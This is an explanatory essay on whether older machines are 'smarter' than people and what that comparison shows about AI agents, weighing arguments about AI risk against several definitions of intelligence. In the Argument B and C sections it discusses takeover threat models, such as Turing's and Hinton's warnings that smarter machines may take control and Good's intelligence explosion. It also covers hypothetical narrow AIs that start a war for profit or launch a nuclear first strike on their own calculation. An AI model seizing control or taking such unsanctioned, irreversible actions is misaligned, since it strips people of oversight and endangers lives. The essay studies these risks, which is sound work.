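# Are Machine Guns, Cars and Calculators "Smarter" Than People? What the Comparison Shows About AI Agents

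## The comparison and the arguments built on it

Machines have long done better than people at particular tasks. A car is faster than any runner, a machine gun fires more bullets than any rifleman, and a calculator adds up a column of figures without mistakes. Artificial intelligence (AI), which gets computers to do work that used to need a human mind, has produced more machines of this sort, and people who argue about whether AI is dangerous often compare it to the older ones. Some conclude that a machine that beats people at thinking is one more useful appliance, while others conclude that machines will replace human minds as they replaced muscles. The machine gun supports a different point, that a machine can be very dangerous without thinking at all.

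Remarks of this kind go back at least to the steam engine. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on machine autonomy, reprints a diary entry by a Lady Richardson about an exchange between the poets Wordsworth and Coleridge. Wordsworth said it was hard not to think of the engine as a living thing with a will of its own. Coleridge agreed, and called it "a giant with one idea". He granted that it was strong and seemed alive, but still thought it very limited. Much of the present dispute is about whether the same description fits AI.

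### Four machines and the rest of the job

A job can be split into choosing the goal, perceiving the situation, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and adjusting when the result is off. A machine can be far better than people at one of these parts while people do all the others.

The Maxim gun, which Hiram Maxim invented in 1884, fires 550 to 600 rounds a minute. A soldier with a Martini–Henry, a British single-shot rifle of the same period, could fire about 12, so the gun is nearly fifty times as fast. (This compares mechanical rate. The gun's 250-round belt lasts less than half a minute at full speed.) As long as the gunner holds the trigger, the recoil of each shot drives the mechanism that ejects the empty case and loads and fires the next cartridge. People do the rest. Commanders choose what to fight over, and a crew of four looks for the enemy, decides when to open fire,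 points the barrel, watches where the bullets strike and adjusts the aim.

An ordinary car, one without self-driving software, divides the work in much the same way. The driver picks the destination, watches the road, decides when to brake and corrects the steering, while the engine supplies the motion. Usain Bolt averaged about 38 kilometres an hour in his 100-metre world record of 9.58 seconds, and a family car on a motorway goes roughly three times as fast for hours. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) treated such contests as irrelevant to thinking. He proposed testing machines through typed questions and answers, partly so as not "to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane".

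Unlike a machine gun or a car, a calculator does part of a mental task. One of the sample questions in Turing's 1950 paper asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer given, after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. The error is probably deliberate, because Turing remarks soon afterwards that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would at once give away a man who pretended to be a machine. He also writes that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, would have been faster than a human clerk working by fixed rules, but about 100 times slower than the computer then running at Manchester. So by 1950 an electronic machine was already more than a hundred times faster than a person at this kind of work. But a calculator carries out only one step of the thinking, much as a car carries out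 a journey that someone else has chosen. A person still has to see that a sum is needed, turn the problem into numbers, pick the operation and notice when the result is absurd.

A chess engine takes over more than that. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in 1997, as the neuroscientist Christof Koch recalls in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* "Advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, may be a better measure of the lead. At first, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, and still contributed a good deal. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as a click on the wrong square, and the human share of the work shrank largely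 to preparing openings beforehand.

So the engine does make decisions. It compares continuations, selects a move, and calculates again after the opponent's reply. But it does this inside a closed game, whose rules fix the board, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Distracting the opponent and stopping the clock are not among the legal moves. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* illustrates this limit with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess to championship level within a day and then did the same with shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero could not have learned to invent rockets, because rocketry is not a board game that a program can play against itself many times while observing its mistakes.

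### How an AI agent works, and some terms

AI agents, the systems at the centre of the current argument, divide the job differently. An *AI agent* is an AI model run in a loop, in which it acts through software, receives the result and chooses the next step with limited human supervision. The model is usually a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that takes in text and produces more. On its own, it answers a question and stops. Engineers turn it into an agent by putting a second, fairly ordinary program around it.

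Suppose a person asks for a task to be done, such as finding out why a website loads slowly and fixing it. The outer program gives the model the task and a list of permitted actions: open a file, run a command, search the web. The model writes the next action, the outer program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write another action. If a repair fails, the outer program returns the error message, and the model can try a different repair. The loop continues until the model reports that the work is finished, a limit on time or money is reached, or a person stops it. Designers can require a person to approve every step, but the loop can run without approval.

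| Machine | Chooses the goal | Perceives | Decides | Executes | Corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | Commanders | Crew | Crew | Gun fires and reloads; crew aims | Crew |
| Ordinary car | Driver | Driver | Driver | Car, under the driver's hands | Driver |
| Calculator | User | User | User | Calculator | User |
| Chess engine | Designers and players | Engine, from the position it receives | Engine | A person or another program moves the piece | Engine, within the game |
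| AI agent | A person sets the task; the model sets the steps | Model, through software | Model | Software, on the model's output | Model, with occasional human checks |

*Superhuman performance* means doing better than the best people on a stated measure of a stated task. All four of the older machines have it, but it implies nothing about their performance on other tasks. A *narrow system*, such as Deep Blue, performs well on one task or a small family of tasks and must be rebuilt or retrained to do others. A *general system* performs many different kinds of tasks, including some it was not built or trained to do. Koch's standard for generality is an ordinary person, who can drive, ski, chat about nearly anything, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away.

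A *tool* extends what its user can do, while the user chooses the goal and carries out or approves each action. An *agent* chooses actions because of their expected effect on an outcome, and would choose differently if it expected different effects. *Planning* is comparing possible sequences of actions by their predicted results before acting, and *adaptation* is changing the plan when the situation differs from what was expected. A chess engine plans and adapts, but only within a game of chess.

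*Capability* means what a system can do on stated tasks under stated conditions. One measure of it for AI agents is the *time horizon*, the length of task a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Power* is the ability to change the world, even against opposition. It depends on capability, access, resources and allies. A Maxim gun in a crate can fire as fast as one on a gunboat, but it gives its owner less power. "Smart" is the hardest of these terms to define, because whether a calculator is smart depends on the definition of intelligence. In the arguments below, it has its loose everyday meaning.

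### Argument A: the harmless machines

The reassuring argument runs like this.

- A1. Machines already beat people at many tasks.
- A2. Those machines are not smart, and they are no threat of their own accord.
- A3. AI beats people in the same sense as those machines do.
- Conclusion: superhuman AI is no special worry.

Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, wrote in Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians* in 2021 that AI "is and will remain a tool". He noted that computers crunch numbers faster than people do, and that "A car – even a bicycle – can go a lot faster than I can run." The computer scientist Jaron Lanier makes a similar comparison in an interview summarised in Landymore's *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*. He says that a car goes faster than a human runner, yet nobody calls it a better runner. He considers talk of AI surpassing human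 ability silly because AI is made out of human abilities. An article in The Next Web uses the example of an axe, which has "superhuman" tree-chopping skills but cannot do anything without a person.

A1 is plainly true. A2 is mostly true, though a machine gun threatens the people in front of it only once somebody has brought it there and aimed it. The dispute is about A3, specifically the words "in the same sense".

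The sound point behind A3 is that people read too much into a win. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, describes how this usually happens. A human Go champion is likely to be clever in other ways, so people assume that a machine that beats everyone at Go must be too, but it need not be. Anyone who inferred from Deep Blue's victory that computers were about to run companies made this mistake. But this shows only that we can't infer general ability from one superhuman performance. Whether some other system has general ability is still an open question, which has to be settled by testing.

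The table above shows why A3 is doubtful for AI agents. The car, the axe and the gun beat people at physical execution, and the calculator beats them at one kind of mental execution. In each case a person still makes the decisions and corrections, which is much of what makes these machines safe to have around. A car journey, for example, ends when the driver stops. An AI agent makes the decisions and many of the corrections itself. The Next Web's remark about the axe applies when somebody types in the agent's task, and after that only to the extent that somebody keeps watching. Turing had noticed a related difference in the hardware. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can carry out any computing process, given a suitable program, so unlike a car, it doesn't have to be redesigned for each new job.

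Marks has a second defence that does not depend on cars. He argues that computers can only follow algorithms, whereas understanding, sentience and creativity are not algorithmic. He cites, among others, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who produces correct Chinese replies by following rules without understanding Chinese. Marks concludes that no unforeseen act of an AI will come from intelligence or intent within it. But A requires a limit on what AI systems can *do*, and even if Marks is right about understanding, a limit on what they experience or understand does not obviously supply one. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without understanding chess in Searle's sense.

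Marks does not claim that AI is free of danger, either. He compares it with electricity, which still kills people but which they have made tolerable with circuit breakers and other safeguards. Some researchers hold a similar but more cautious view. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a large machine-learning conference, defends thinking about AI as "normal technology", but adds that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This condition, which cars don't need, means that AI could stop resembling older technology. Lanier takes little comfort from his own comparison. He thinks people may use AI to make one another mutually unintelligible, or insane, and that humanity could die of it.

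### Argument B: muscles, then minds

The alarming argument starts from the same machines.

- B1. Machines overtook human muscle.
- B2. Machines will overtake human minds as well.
- B3. Whoever is smartest holds power.
- Conclusion: machines will come to hold power over people.

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, opens one of its articles by saying that bulldozers are much stronger than people and aeroplanes much faster, and that "similarly" machines can probably become much more capable at general problem-solving. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC on the day of the award that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, except that it would exceed people's intellectual rather than physical capabilities. The University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines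 around the world* also reports his worry that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control.

B1 gives B2 very little support by itself. Engineers' success in building machines stronger than people does not show that they can build smarter ones, and the word "similarly" makes this gap easy to miss. AISafety.info gives better reasons further down the page. Evolution could not plan ahead, and humans are only the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is no particular reason to think they are close to the best one. A human head has to fit through the birth canal, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than in a brain. Engineers can copy a trained model as easily as any other file. These arguments are about brains and computers, so B1 makes them neither stronger nor weaker.

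Machines that surpass human minds are in one respect more worrying than machines that surpass human muscles. I. J. Good, a statistician, described the reason as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. In a 1965 passage that Koch quotes in Scientific American, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Muscle power never compounded in this way, because a bulldozer's strength does not help design the next bulldozer. Good's argument relies heavily on his definition, however, which requires superiority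 in *all* intellectual activities. A machine that excels at chess and arithmetic does not start the process, but one that was superior only at designing AI presumably would, which is why Narayanan makes his exception there.

Good saw benefits as well as dangers in an ultraintelligent machine. Good (1965) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In an extract included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that error does not undermine the mechanism he described.

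Argument B depends on B3, because someone could accept all the claims about ultraintelligence and still deny that power follows from it. Turing moved quickly from intelligence to power. In a 1951 lecture excerpted by Muehlhauser, he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists states as a general law that intelligence yields power, because a smarter organism can modify its environment more effectively to achieve its goals. Hinton argues from examples. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says that "on the whole, more intelligent things are not controlled by less intelligent things". The only good exception he can think of is a baby controlling its mother, which he says took a lot of evolution to produce.

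These cases give the argument limited support, because they are few and all involve living creatures, whose drives evolution shaped along with their intelligence. The history of muscle, where B begins, is evidence against this premise. Steam engines became stronger than people but did not come to rule them. The power went to the people who owned the engines, as the power of the Maxim gun went to the colonial armies that carried it. A defender of B could reply that someone else can direct a machine's strength, whereas intelligence does the directing, so a machine that takes over that role may leave its owner with nothing to direct. This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes B an argument more about deciding and correcting than about being smart. It also leaves out much of what power consists of. AISafety.info considers the objection that human success depends more on determination or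 courage than on intelligence, and answers that developers could optimise an AI system for those traits too. That may be true, but access, resources and allies are not traits of a system, and a very clever system that lacked all three would have to get them from somewhere.

Hinton himself draws a weaker conclusion than B does. He calls people crazy if they are sure that all will be well, or if they are sure that the machines will take over.

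### Argument C: the gun that does not think

A third argument tries to get round the whole question of intelligence.

- C1. A machine gun is deadly and has no intelligence.
- C2. So a machine can be dangerous without being smart.
- C3. What makes a machine dangerous is what it can do and what directs it; how smart it is makes no difference.
- Conclusion: the danger of AI does not depend on whether AI is smart.

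C2 is true, and it is a useful answer to anyone who thinks that AI must be harmless because it does not "really" think. Koch gives two imagined cases. A narrow AI built to maximise investment returns regardless of the consequences might set off a war and profit by hedging stocks in the affected industries. A narrow military AI with a connection to nuclear missiles might launch a first strike because it calculated that waiting would lead to more deaths on its own side. Neither would have to be "supersmart", in his word. But the less access a machine starts with, the more it must work out for itself. The military system needs hardly any ability beyond the calculation, because its designers have already given it the missiles. The investment system needs considerable capability, even though it is called narrow, because it has to foresee how a war would move prices and find a way to start one.

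Some machines are dangerous because they are less smart than people suppose. The *Communications of the ACM* article raises the concern that a medical system may recommend the wrong treatment in a case outside its expertise, and that people may trust it there because it did well elsewhere. A fast machine can also do harm without being smart. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions the trading firm Knight Capital and explains that high-speed trading firms cannot put many people in the loop, so when a program goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone understands why.

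The dispute over C depends on C3, which does not follow from C2. The fact that a thing can be dangerous without intelligence does not show that intelligence adds nothing to the danger. Poisonous plants are dangerous without moving, but a snake's ability to move still makes it more dangerous. The gun is also a poor example of danger without intelligence, because its crew supplied the intelligence. A soldier who takes cover from a Maxim gun is protected from its current position, but the four people operating it saw where he went and can carry it to a better one.

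## What "smarter" means under the main definitions of intelligence

None of the three arguments defines "smart". An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus criticizes podcast guests who predict superintelligence for the same omission. According to the essay, they go from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing" without arguing for either step. Several researchers have defined intelligence precisely enough to check the first step. None of their definitions ranks a gun, a car or a calculator above a person, but the reasons differ, and the differences affect where each definition would place an AI agent.

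### Reaching goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed the common features of earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They use "agent" more loosely than the definition above, for anything that receives signals and sends signals back. An environment takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when the environment tosses two fifty-cent coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a better agent notices this after some rounds and changes its guess.

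Their formula adds up the agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
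- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. This is an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and the formula gives simple ones the most weight. The justification is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want agents to do well on average if they expect simple patterns, and the weights make this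 happen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which leaves the weights in need of another justification.

Deep Blue scores very low. It does extremely well at chess, but chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long (an invented figure), perfect play would add 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. In other environments, Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic learning program that records which actions have worked best after each observation and usually repeats them. They also remark that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player if the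 rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help.

A calculator has the same weakness, but it might still outscore Deep Blue, because a program that poses arithmetic problems is probably shorter than one that plays chess. A machine gun barely fits the framework. One could treat it as an agent that responds to every trigger pull in the same way, but it would then be rewarded only where that response happened to work. The same is true of an ordinary car, since the driver makes all the decisions.

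Self-driving cars fit better, and they show that a high score does not guarantee skill at a particular task. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal, which no computer can run exactly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it lacks the good deal of knowledge about our world that systems built for it start with. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

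A person's rank is less clear. People can spot the patterns in very simple environments, which by the reasoning above is enough to put them ahead of Deep Blue. But Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing what the senses deliver, and they leave open whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs. Nobody can calculate the answer, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true score in the limit, and that a practical test is therefore not straightforward to build.

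For present-day AI, the measure serves as a guide rather than a calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could narrow the set to tasks of current and future human interest. It uses "superintelligence" for systems that outperform people at virtually all tasks of human interest. This rules out AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. According to the report, current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level overall.

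Whether something is "better than people" also depends on what tools the people have. If they could use any tool, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by comparing AI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, using the technology of 2010.

### A worked case with three environments

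Suppose there were only three environments: sums, a maze and the coin game. A specialist, like a calculator, collects the full reward for sums and nothing in the other two. A generalist is poor at sums and good at the other two. The shortest programs for sums, the maze and the coin game are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one reference machine, and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on another.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
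|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 1 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Maze | 0 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Coin game | 0 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On machine 1, the specialist scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.4, so the system that can only do sums ranks as smarter. On machine 2, the specialist scores 0.125 and the generalist scores 0.025 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.625, so the ranking reverses even though neither system's behavior has changed.

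The weights can change because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for sums can describe the sums environment very briefly, and one with a built-in coin game can do the same for the coin environment. But moving to another reference machine lengthens any program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. In the toy case two bits are enough, so no weight changes by more than a factor of four, though that is enough to reverse this ranking.

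Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. For the agent that does nothing, they can choose a machine on which a very short program describes a world that carries on normally until the agent acts, then gives zero reward forever. Because the program is so short, this world has enough weight to put the agent's score near the maximum. With another choice of machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

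Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. One could require that a new machine be easy to translate to and from a trusted one, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

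Unlike the toy case, the real sum covers infinitely many environments, and nobody can compute the weights. The table also uses fixed rewards, whereas a real agent earns its reward over time and may improve as it learns. The toy specialist wins on machine 1 only because its one task happens to be the simplest of the three. Deep Blue would win that way only if somebody picked a reference machine with chess built into it, and nobody who wanted to measure general ability would do that. So the objection does little to support calling the older machines "smarter". It matters more when comparing an AI agent with a person, because each does better than the other at some things, and the weights can then determine which of them is "smarter".

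### Learning a skill from little

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objects in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to inferring intelligence from skill, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a given task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) roughly summarises his formula as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the system needed.

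Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill level at chess, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after 10 million. If we simply divide skill by practice, the first is 10,000 times as efficient, so on this definition it is more intelligent as far as chess is concerned.

A perfect calculator scores zero. It does sums as well on the day it leaves the factory as it does ten years later, so it never acquires a skill and the top of the fraction is zero. Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" that it produces. When a training procedure produces a neural network that plays one video game, the procedure is the intelligent system and the network is the skill program. Similarly, a calculator is a skill program, and the intelligent system that produced it was a team of engineers. The same is true of Deep Blue. AlphaZero's training procedure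 did acquire skill at chess and then at shogi, so it scores above zero, but it needed a very large number of practice games.

This explains an old grievance among AI researchers, that people stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. Chollet quotes one version: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright." He answers that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A program may have acquired the same skill in a different way, so it is a mistake to infer that a Go machine is clever because a human Go champion is.

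Chollet thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, so it has no single absolute scale, and that the human range is narrower than people suppose. For example, people can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's universal measure and wants tests that compare machines with people on human tasks. These tests should assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. He built a set of puzzles called ARC for this purpose. Genewein and colleagues raise the option of narrowing the universal measure to tasks of human interest, which would bring it closer to Chollet's approach.

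This definition is hard to apply to AI agents. Chollet compares systems with similar priors and amounts of practice, but a language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It is also unclear which system to judge. If the trained model is a finished skill program, its skills should be credited to the training procedure. But an agent that works out how to use unfamiliar software from its error messages is acquiring some skill as it works. Genewein and colleagues meet the same difficulty with AIXI, and say it should be compared with a model's design and training method, not with the trained model.

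A system can score low on efficiency and still be capable, since a model that was very inefficient at learning to write software can still write it. The score matters most when circumstances change in ways the training did not cover. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, expresses doubt that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself.

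### Finding means to an end

Writers who worry about advanced AI often define intelligence by what a system can bring about. According to a summary in Notes from the Circus, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* defines intelligence roughly as the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which means finding effective ways to achieve a goal. A system can be intelligent in this sense without having sensible goals or experiencing anything.

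Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, prefers to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". To optimise is to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Almost none of the ways to put together a heap of steel and brass parts would produce a working machine gun, so Hiram Maxim was optimising when he found one that did. "Cross-domain" means that the system can do this in many different fields, and "efficient" means that it does so without using too many resources. In a follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he dismisses the definitions in dictionaries and psychology as "mere black boxes containing human parts". He seems to object that they rely on human abilities which themselves need explaining.

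The gun optimises nothing, because its crew does the aiming. Hundreds of bullets in one small area is an unlikely outcome, and might be called a small target, but Maxim and the gunner, not the gun, selected it from the alternatives. The same is true of a car and its driver. A calculator does find one right number among very many, but it follows a fixed procedure and multiplies whatever figures are entered, even if they are wrong.

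A chess engine finds means to an end better than any person does, but only within chess. Bostrom's definition, as summarised, has no rule for weighing chess against everything else, so we cannot use it to decide how much this ability counts. Yudkowsky's definition includes the word "cross-domain", so the engine cannot rank high under it.

The word "efficient" is harder to apply. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, calls Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Yudkowsky would divide optimization power by the resources used. Legg and Hutter reject this, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. The result also depends on which resources we count. Deep Blue relied heavily on brute-force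 search, so it looks inefficient if we count the positions it examined, while a calculator looks very efficient if we count the energy it uses per sum. Unless intelligence also requires ability in many domains, efficiency could rank the calculator above the person using it.

An AI agent fits both definitions better than the older machines do, because it selects steps towards a result and can do so in many fields. Whether it does this better than a person depends on the field and on how much computing power it may use. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about superintelligence, calls the human capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization a temporary marker. It notes how far machines have surpassed us at arithmetic and sees no reason in principle why they could not surpass us at general reasoning by a similar margin. There may be no such reason, but arithmetic is weak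 evidence for this. A calculator has hardly any intelligence by the chapter's own definition, so its superiority at arithmetic does not make it an example of a machine with more intelligence than a person.

### Many dimensions and no single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. In the version of his essay on his own site, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he challenges readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. No scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is "a genius in math". But Google's memory does not lead us to call it superhuman, since we do many other things better.

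*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's starting definition. But it argues that any reduction of this ability to a single linear quantity is arbitrary. In the toy case, each system earns separate rewards for sums, mazes and coins, and turning these into a single score requires an arbitrary choice of weights. The paper also predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some domains with errors that few humans would make.

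This is a good objection to a single scale, but it does not make "smarter" meaningless. A flat that is cheaper, larger and quieter than another is better on those points, even if nobody can say how many square metres a quiet street is worth. In a *partial ordering*, as mathematicians call this, one thing ranks above another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one, and some pairs have no ranking. In the toy case neither system ranks above the other, which is why the weights could reverse the result. With a calculator, the generalist also collects the full reward for sums. It then scores 0.8 against the specialist's 0.5 on machine 1, and 0.725 against 0.125 on machine 2. It will win with any positive weights, because the specialist no longer does anything better.

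The comparison can be meaningful even if it covers only the dimensions that matter to the question. In a 2015 radio interview, which Notes from the Circus discusses, Bostrom gave the example that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. Gorillas are stronger than people, and perhaps better at some mental tasks in a forest, such as remembering where the fruit is. But who decides whether the forest stays standing presumably depends on long-range planning, language, making tools and organising large groups, and people are better at all of these.

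The Technium essay also argues that no single machine will do everything better than a person, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose device cannot outperform specialised ones. Even if that is true of specialised devices, a general system only has to outperform people to surpass them. It could lose to Deep Blue at chess and to a calculator at sums while beating nearly everyone at both, and it could also use the calculator. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a CITP post on a Princeton University technology policy blog, likewise finds the case against superhuman AI unconvincing.

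The reply from partial orderings fails, however, if we compare agents across every possible environment. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent then ranks above any other, however stupid the other is. For any two agents that behave differently, some possible environment rewards the stupid one for its choice and gives the clever one nothing from then on. So somebody has to choose a list of dimensions, and that choice can determine the result.

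Longer lists of dimensions also make a clear win less likely. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of beating a person on any one dimension, and the dimensions are independent. It has a 59% chance of winning on all of 5 dimensions, but only a 12% chance of winning on all of 20. Real abilities are not independent, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. Genewein and colleagues expect the abilities of actual systems to be "jagged" compared with human ones, far ahead in some places and behind in others. When the dimensions that matter include some of each, the partial ordering cannot rank the system against a person. We then need weights again, a narrower question, or a direct test of the machine on the job. One weakness may ruin a whole plan, or the system may get around it by hiring a person to do that part.

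The table applies each definition to the five machines, with the partial ordering in the last column.

| Is it smarter than a person? | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Better on every dimension that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | No, it has one fixed response | No, it learns nothing | No, it finds no means to any end | No, it optimises nothing | Only if the question is rate of fire |
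| Ordinary car | No, the driver decides | No, it learns nothing | No, the driver chooses the route | No, it optimises nothing | Only if the question is speed or endurance on a road |
| Calculator | No, it succeeds only at sums | No, it gains no skill | No, the user knows what the sum is for | No, it has one domain, though it is very efficient there | Only if the question is arithmetic |
| Chess engine | No, chess has a tiny weight | No for Deep Blue; AlphaZero's training procedure has some intelligence but needs a lot of practice | In chess | No, it has one domain | Only if the question is chess |
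| AI agent | Unknown, since nobody can compute either score | Unclear, since it has had far more training data than a person | In some fields | Depends on the fields and on the resources counted | For some questions; for others there is no ranking |

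## Being best at one task and being able at many

Several of the definitions above make breadth part of intelligence, but none specifies how much breadth a machine needs to count as a rival to people. Without a breadth requirement, "superintelligence" means very little. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that if the word meant only exceeding human intelligence at something, a basic calculator would qualify, because no person comes close to it at arithmetic. A dog that catches drug smugglers might also qualify.

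Nick Bostrom dealt with this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Myths quotes his definition of superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". A calculator doesn't qualify because arithmetic is a single, narrow domain. A chess engine doesn't qualify for the same reason, however much better it plays than the world champion. The definition also requires outperforming the best people, so a system that did everything slightly better than an average adult would be general but not superintelligent. But Bostrom doesn't specify how many domains count as "many", and it is unclear whether a system far ahead in most domains but hopeless in a few would qualify.

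### Degrees of generality

AlphaZero is hard to classify as narrow or general. DeepMind gave it the rules of a game and had it play against itself a huge number of times, adjusting a neural network towards moves that led to wins. The same method produced champion-level play in Go, chess and shogi, with a separate network for each game. The chess network is as narrow as Deep Blue and could not play Go. The learning method is broader, since it can presumably master most board games with fixed rules and a clear winner, though not a subject like rocketry.

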